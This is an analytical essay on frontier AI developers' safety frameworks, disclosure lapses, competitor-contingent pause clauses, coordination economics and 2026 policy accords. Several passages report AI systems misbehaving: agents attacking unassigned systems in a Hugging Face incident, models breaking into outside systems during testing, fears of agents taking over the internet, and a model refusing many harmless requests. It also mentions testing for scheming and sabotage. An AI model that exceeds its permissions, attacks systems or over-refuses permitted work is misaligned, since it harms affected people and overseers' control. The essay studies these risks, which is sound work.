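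xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before it had finished the framework. The model came without a system card, the report on a model's testing that leading developers normally publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI said it had tested the model internally. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release, dated the same day as its finished framework.

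| xAI document | When it was due | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety framework | May 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 model card | July 2025, at release | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.5 model card | 8 July 2026, at release | after the release |
| Grok 4.6 model card | 12 August 2026, at release | 12 August 2026 |

xAI soon broke the framework it had just written. According to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, company documents showed that a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1 violated its terms. So xAI went from lacking a rule to breaking one, which is some progress in transparency, since outsiders could check the model against a published standard.

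The most serious harm came from Grok's image tools. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026, alleging that it knowingly failed to block sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. O'Shei (2026), in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, reports an estimate from Virginia's filing that Grok generated three million sexualised images in ten days around the start of the year, including roughly 23,000 of children. O'Shei argues that the failure was not technical, because developers already knew how to filter such requests. The courts have not yet ruled on what the company knew.

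xAI published a new framework on 31 December 2025, around the time of the image scandal, to comply with California law. The document covered malicious use and loss of control, with particular attention to catastrophes. A company can meet the norm of publishing a framework and still cause widespread harm of a kind that the framework barely addresses.

A former engineer has also alleged that xAI fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). He repeated his account to the New York City Council in October (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). This remains one person's claim, but the index's reviewers separately found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

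### What xAI changed in 2026

The reviewers had complained that nothing connected xAI's danger thresholds to its release decisions. A version of the framework dated 30 June, after the index's cut-off, partly addresses this complaint. xAI (2026) now says it must judge a model's risks acceptable before releasing it to the public. However, the new framework contains no numerical thresholds, which the August and December 2025 versions were supposed to include. The commitment is firmer, but the standard is vaguer and xAI decides whether it has met it.

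Eight days later it released Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to handyai's *Model Drop*. It published the card after the launch. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 in August and published its card the same day. Grok 4.7 also has a card.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to describe what the model can do. Capability results fill 21 pages, and tests of dangerous knowledge, refusals and honesty fill about 12. Outside companies ran many of the capability tests, but its table of contents lists no outside safety testing. Five days after publication, SpaceXAI corrected results on four tests, including the self-harm and honesty tests.

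The Grok 4.6 card does fill one gap by including three tests of whether the model can do AI research, an ability that might speed up development beyond anyone's control. Reviewers had criticised xAI for publishing no such data. The tests appear under the heading "R&D enablement", where SpaceXAI presents a high score as a benefit to customers.

### What Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence have published

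Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026 and published test results the same day. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers help with weapons and hacking, manipulation of users, deception and sabotage. The company found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities" in its tests for loss of control. On one test of resistance to harmful requests, Inkling scored 78%, ahead of the five other open models listed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 36% and Claude Fable 5 scored 96%, though Fable 5 also did much worse than the others on harmless requests.

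The card is short. The programmer Simon Willison found it much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. A separate essay, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, supplies more detail:

- Scale AI tested for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how Inkling treats vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

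The company also retrained copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, as anyone who downloads it could. These copies gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. This is a serious effort for a first release by a company with about 100 staff, and it compares well with xAI's on outside testing.

Thinking Machines used a less reassuring standard. It mainly assessed whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. If a less careful developer releases a somewhat more dangerous model, every later developer can release something equally dangerous and truthfully report that it added little risk. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It describes the essay as "not a complete release standard" and promises a fuller framework with conditions for stopping.

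Safe Superintelligence is not on METR's list and has released no model, so it has had no occasion to publish test results. Outsiders can't check its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities. Most safety norms apply at release, but a model that can do AI research or escape its developer's control could be dangerous before then. A laboratory that plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence could follow every release norm and still tell the public nothing during the riskiest years.

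### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that this leaves room for changes "contingent upon competitor behaviors".

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever other companies did. The reviewers found that version 3.0 of its policy commits it only to consider pausing, and that the decision depends partly on competitors. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own.

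There is a reasonable case for clauses that let a company relax its safety commitments when a rival has no comparable safeguards. If the rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that stops alone loses its competitive position and prevents little harm. A weaker promise that a company would keep may also be better than a stronger one it would certainly break under pressure.

A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without proper ones makes the company's standards depend on its least careful competitor, so the number of competitors matters. Suppose each capable competitor independently has a 10% chance of releasing such a model. The chance that at least one does so is 27% with three competitors and 57% with eight. A developer well behind the frontier should not count yet, because its models are not dangerous enough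 to trigger the clause. A developer with xAI's record and a frontier model is more likely than the average competitor to trigger it.

### Whether the established firms did it to one another

The four companies that weakened their pause commitments did so by early June 2026. Thinking Machines released its first model in July, and Safe Superintelligence has not released one. Neither newcomer can have prompted the changes, unless the older companies were reacting to what they feared it might build.

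xAI and DeepSeek are more plausible causes. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and xAI released Grok 3 in February, shortly before OpenAI added its clause. However, OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic at the time, and those companies were probably more of a threat to its sales. The concentration of paid sales on OpenRouter points the same way.

Established firms were also neglecting the reporting norm before xAI released Grok 4. In spring 2025, OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. xAI's lapse with Grok 4 was worse because the company was presenting the model as its best, but that lapse came months after OpenAI's and Google's, so it can't have caused them.

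Pressure among the leaders is therefore the better explanation for most of the retreat. But newcomers may still have contributed, because Anthropic was one in 2021. If competition with Anthropic made OpenAI less cautious in 2025, Anthropic's entry weakened a norm several years later. Similarly, a laboratory that looks harmless in 2026 could be one of the rivals that other companies cite in 2030 to justify being less cautious.

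Politics may also have mattered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration shifted its focus from managing AI's risks to winning a race with China. After that shift, companies that loosened their voluntary promises had less reason to fear federal regulation, regardless of how many competitors they had.

### Laws that start at $500 million in revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made several of these norms legal requirements. It requires developers to publish a framework, post a report before giving others access to a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

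Under the law, a model counts as frontier only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as TensorFeed explains. Smaller frontier developers must still post a shorter report when they release a model and report critical incidents, but they don't have to publish a framework.

xAI is well above the revenue line. Its December framework appeared the day before the law took effect. The missing Grok 4.5 card raises the question of whether xAI complied in July. The answer depends on how much compute the model took and whether the company had posted the required information somewhere else.

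Thinking Machines falls below California's compute threshold, regardless of its revenue. By the earlier estimate, training Inkling took about a ninth of the threshold. California also counts later stages of training, which that estimate leaves out, but they would have to increase the total about ninefold to reach the threshold. A company can therefore come within months of the frontier without being a frontier developer under California law.

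The revenue threshold matters more for Safe Superintelligence. At the prices used earlier for a typical run, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $220 million, a small part of the $8 billion the company has probably raised. It could train a model well above the compute threshold, and California would not require a framework from it until its revenue reached $500 million. It also would not have to produce a release report while it kept the model to itself.

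The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, so it would have applied to a well-funded laboratory with no customers. In the amended law, which takes effect in 2027, lawmakers replaced this spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

Exempting small companies makes sense when the paperwork would cost them a lot and their models can do little damage. The compute threshold already excludes weak models, so the revenue threshold adds an exemption only for laboratories that have powerful models and few sales. A laboratory that can spend $220 million on one training run can afford to write a framework.

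The European Union has no such revenue test. Thinking Machines published a summary of Inkling's training data for the European market on the day of release. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and Inkling is close to the EU threshold. xAI also took the risk categories in its June framework from the EU's code of practice. In both cases, European rules seem to have influenced a newcomer that voluntary norms or American law had affected late or not at all.

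### Before and after

No company joined the frontier between the index's December and July editions, yet four of the eight companies rated both times received lower grades, and only Meta received a higher one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers had already become less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before. Norms can therefore weaken without a new entrant, although earlier entrants may have a delayed effect.

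These comparisons can't isolate the effect of entry. Newcomers arrive when investors expect AI to become more valuable, and the same expectation gives established companies more to lose by waiting. Models also became more dangerous over the period, so a company that did the same amount of testing as before could deserve a lower grade. New laws countered these pressures. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, even while all but xAI were weakening their promises to pause.

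A better test would use companies' internal records of release decisions. If a company shortened its safety tests because of a rival's launch, those records should show whether the rival was Google or a laboratory founded the year before. Developers don't publish these records, and neither California's law nor the index calls for their disclosure.

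## Whether a few leading firms can coordinate

An agreement among frontier developers to test carefully or slow down would have the same weakness as a price-fixing cartel. Each member would gain by breaking it while the others kept to it. Economists have a simple condition for when a cartel can survive despite this incentive, and it depends on the number of members.

### The cartel condition

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and can earn a total profit of 1 in every period if they all keep their prices high. Each gets 1/n. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period. The others then find out, prices collapse and nobody earns anything again. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next period. To each firm, cooperation is worth

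(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 ÷ [n × (1 − δ)]

A firm that cheats gets 1, so n firms can sustain cooperation only if their discount factor, δ, is at least 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five.

A period is the time it takes to detect cheating, so the condition also gives the longest detection time at which the agreement can hold. The table assumes that firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The last column adds a 50% chance each year that the contest ends permanently, leaving nothing to share.

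| Firms | Minimum δ | Longest delay, lasting contest | Longest delay, contest that may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 60 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 35 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 19 months | 3 months |
| 8 | 0.88 | 11 months | 2 months |

In a stable industry, eight firms could keep an agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for most of a year. But executives who expect AI to surpass people within a few years don't think their industry is stable. If they knew exactly when the competition would end, even two firms couldn't keep an agreement. Neither would have a reason to cooperate in the last period, so neither would have one in the period before, and so on back to the start.

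The condition also assumes equal firms. If their shares differ, one weak member can break an agreement that the leaders would all keep, because a firm with a share s of the cartel's profit will cooperate only if its δ is at least 1 − s. In the lasting contest, a leader with a 40% share would cooperate even if cheating took three and a half years to detect, while a firm with 2% would cheat if it could go undetected for two months. A laboratory with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, has no profit to protect and would need some other reason to comply.

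An agreement to limit the speed of AI development differs from a cartel in some ways. A laboratory that secretly trains faster gains a lead rather than the whole market, and if the others punish it by racing again, they also endanger themselves.

### When two firms race and when they pause

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Safety measures improve at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while these measures can handle the more advanced firm's technology. Beyond that point, the firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the safety measures improve.

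Racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the yearly risk from racing is constant, two thresholds determine what happens:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

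Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% and safety improves at half of full speed. Each firm's profit grows by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, the firms prefer racing even to a pact that works perfectly. A leader that slows alone gives up 15 percentage points of growth, so slowing is in its own interest only if the risk is above 15% a year.

Between 5% and 15%, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough to make it race. If the two firms are level and only one slows down, the danger doesn't fall, because the other still pushes the frontier forward. Both firms can therefore keep racing even when both would prefer to stop.

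Pacing can also fail if the firms start too late. When capabilities are already far ahead of safety, a pause has to last a long time, and the existing models remain dangerous throughout. If the gap is large enough, the firms would rather keep racing.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A cheat can use the delay to build a lead that its rival can't take back. With the same growth rates and a discount rate of 15%, their formulas give these limits:

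| Yearly risk from racing | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | nearly 6 years |
| 15% or more | any |

If everything happened ten times as fast, which may be closer to AI in 2026, the limits would be ten times shorter, and the limit in the second row would be less than three weeks. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for third-party evaluators who work inside each company and can report progress before deployment.

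The model may overstate the likelihood of pacing because it leaves out the prize for finishing first, which drives the race in Gan's model. It also assumes that both firms know the risk, but real executives disagree about it. One who thinks the risk is 3% will race against one who thinks it is 10%.

### Two White House agreements

In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which models had broken into outside systems during testing, six executives signed President Trump's agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

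Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
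3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts test models before release | Auditor checks the company's controls |
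| Main recipient of reports | The public | A committee of the board |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |
| Limit on speed | None | None |

Only four companies signed both agreements. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier eight months after the first, and xAI, which launched publicly in the same month as the first agreement, signed only the second. A pact among today's leaders therefore has to allow for members joining and leaving.

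The voluntary White House AI safety accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company is responsible for safety. But the companies that signed it already followed several of its practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

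The firms' record on earlier promises gives some reason to doubt that they can coordinate. OpenAI and Google both signed those promises in 2023, and by spring 2025 each had skipped or delayed a safety report. The 2026 accord did not visibly slow anyone at first. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products on the day of the signing.

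Still, all five developers that Epoch AI placed at the frontier signed the same document, so they could agree on a text when it required little of them.

### Amodei's proposals to slow down

Before the accord, Amodei (2026) had called for a slowdown of more than two weeks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted it because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk, because current models are advanced enough to learn from.

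His plan had three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. They and Amodei represented four of the five frontier developers. Their support was easy to give, however, because none of them had to accept a particular limit.

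*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation in November. Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. He still considered a complete pause neither possible nor desirable. The speed limit would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should have to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

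Amodei's turn to legislation fits Gan's model, in which restraint by one lab achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all three labs would.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he had made a similar accusation in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

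A rule that freezes the order of the companies helps the leader, but Amodei's wait could let rivals catch up. Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind the frontier in December. If the wait applied to American leaders but not to Moonshot, a single wait of 60 to 90 days could erase most of that lead, to the extent that Moonshot does its own research.

Some details of the plan also fit badly with the accusation. Companies that want protection usually ask for immunity from lawsuits and for one weak national law to replace stricter state laws. Passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, show that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions, but he complains that by staying in front, Anthropic encourages other companies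 to race.

Compliance costs would still favour large companies. If a team of embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year, OpenAI would pay about 0.15% of its 2025 revenue, while Thinking Machines would pay 1% of its $2 billion funding round every year. That would burden a well-funded newcomer but probably not keep it out. A licence that took a year to obtain would be much more damaging.

### Antitrust law

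American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, however few there are. An agreement to develop AI more slowly resembles an agreement to produce less, which is a classic antitrust offence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation ranging from testing each other's models and sharing incident reports to jointly pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. Antitrust authorities might see these as restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market or exchanging sensitive information.

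Leading AI firms already cooperate on some safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six companies share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust prosecution can prevent further cooperation. The US antitrust authorities published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024.

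Amodei wrote that the government would have to mediate talks about pace "or at least enable" them. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the executives' public statements that day.

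Praising a rival's essay may fall well short of an agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the specific limits a pact would need.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would therefore avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. Such a law would be hard to pass. Trump has resisted new safety rules, and Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, described lawmakers and White House officials in October as losing patience with the industry's leaders.

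### Checking that rivals comply

Companies would also need to know whether their rivals were keeping a pact. They could learn little about this from published models, because a developer can privately use a much stronger model for its research. The accord's outside auditors assess whether safety controls work, not how fast a company is progressing.

Embedded evaluators could also see which models a company was training, how much compute it used and whether an unreleased model was already helping with research. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. The arrangement has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

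The number of companies matters less if they all use the same outside evaluator. If every pair of companies inspected each other, five companies would need ten arrangements and eight would need 28. With a shared evaluator, they would need only five and eight. Rivals would also be more willing to show their secrets to an evaluator than to each other. But even if the evaluator had full access, the companies would still have to decide what pace of development is too fast, and compute alone wouldn't measure that pace because better methods can improve a model without more compute.

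### Companies outside the room

Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met at the White House on 4 August 2026 and accepted a voluntary system under which a developer can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. The administration decided not to publish the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the rules.

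Smaller and open-source laboratories feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The system reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and could threaten national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models seem to be excluded. Avoiding a review might help their developers catch up, but they may also be unable to get the approval that customers want.

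The laboratories' complaint is reasonable even if the rules are good, because a company can't prepare for a standard it isn't allowed to read. Leaving these laboratories out also weakens the system. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI publish their weights, so their models would not be reviewed, however capable they became. The system also excludes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models worry Washington most.

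No Chinese developer signed the accord either. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei would keep China behind by restricting its access to chips, and use some of the lead to develop AI more carefully. This plan works only if the lead lasts longer than the slowdown. It also gives China less reason to join a pact, because China would be accepting limits from a country that is trying to hold it back.

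### Whether two firms would have done better

There is little sign that the number of companies prevented an agreement on speed in 2026. Within a day, four of the five leading developers supported slowing down, and all five later signed the accord. No reports describe a single company blocking a specific limit, and the talks don't seem to have reached the stage of negotiating one.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had been the only firms left at the frontier, they would have needed legal permission to agree on a limit and a way to see each other's unreleased models. Moonshot would still have been about three months behind, and the administration would still have wanted American companies to press ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can fail to cooperate even without these obstacles, because each expects the other to race.

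Two companies could have tolerated slower detection of cheating than eight could, and would have been less likely to include an executive who thinks the danger is small or a laboratory with nothing to lose. The number of companies would probably matter more once serious negotiation began and each company had to accept a limit that cost it money.

Having few firms would still not make up for poor verification. In the contest that may end at any time, five firms that could detect cheating within a month would meet the cartel condition, but two firms that needed a year to do so would not.
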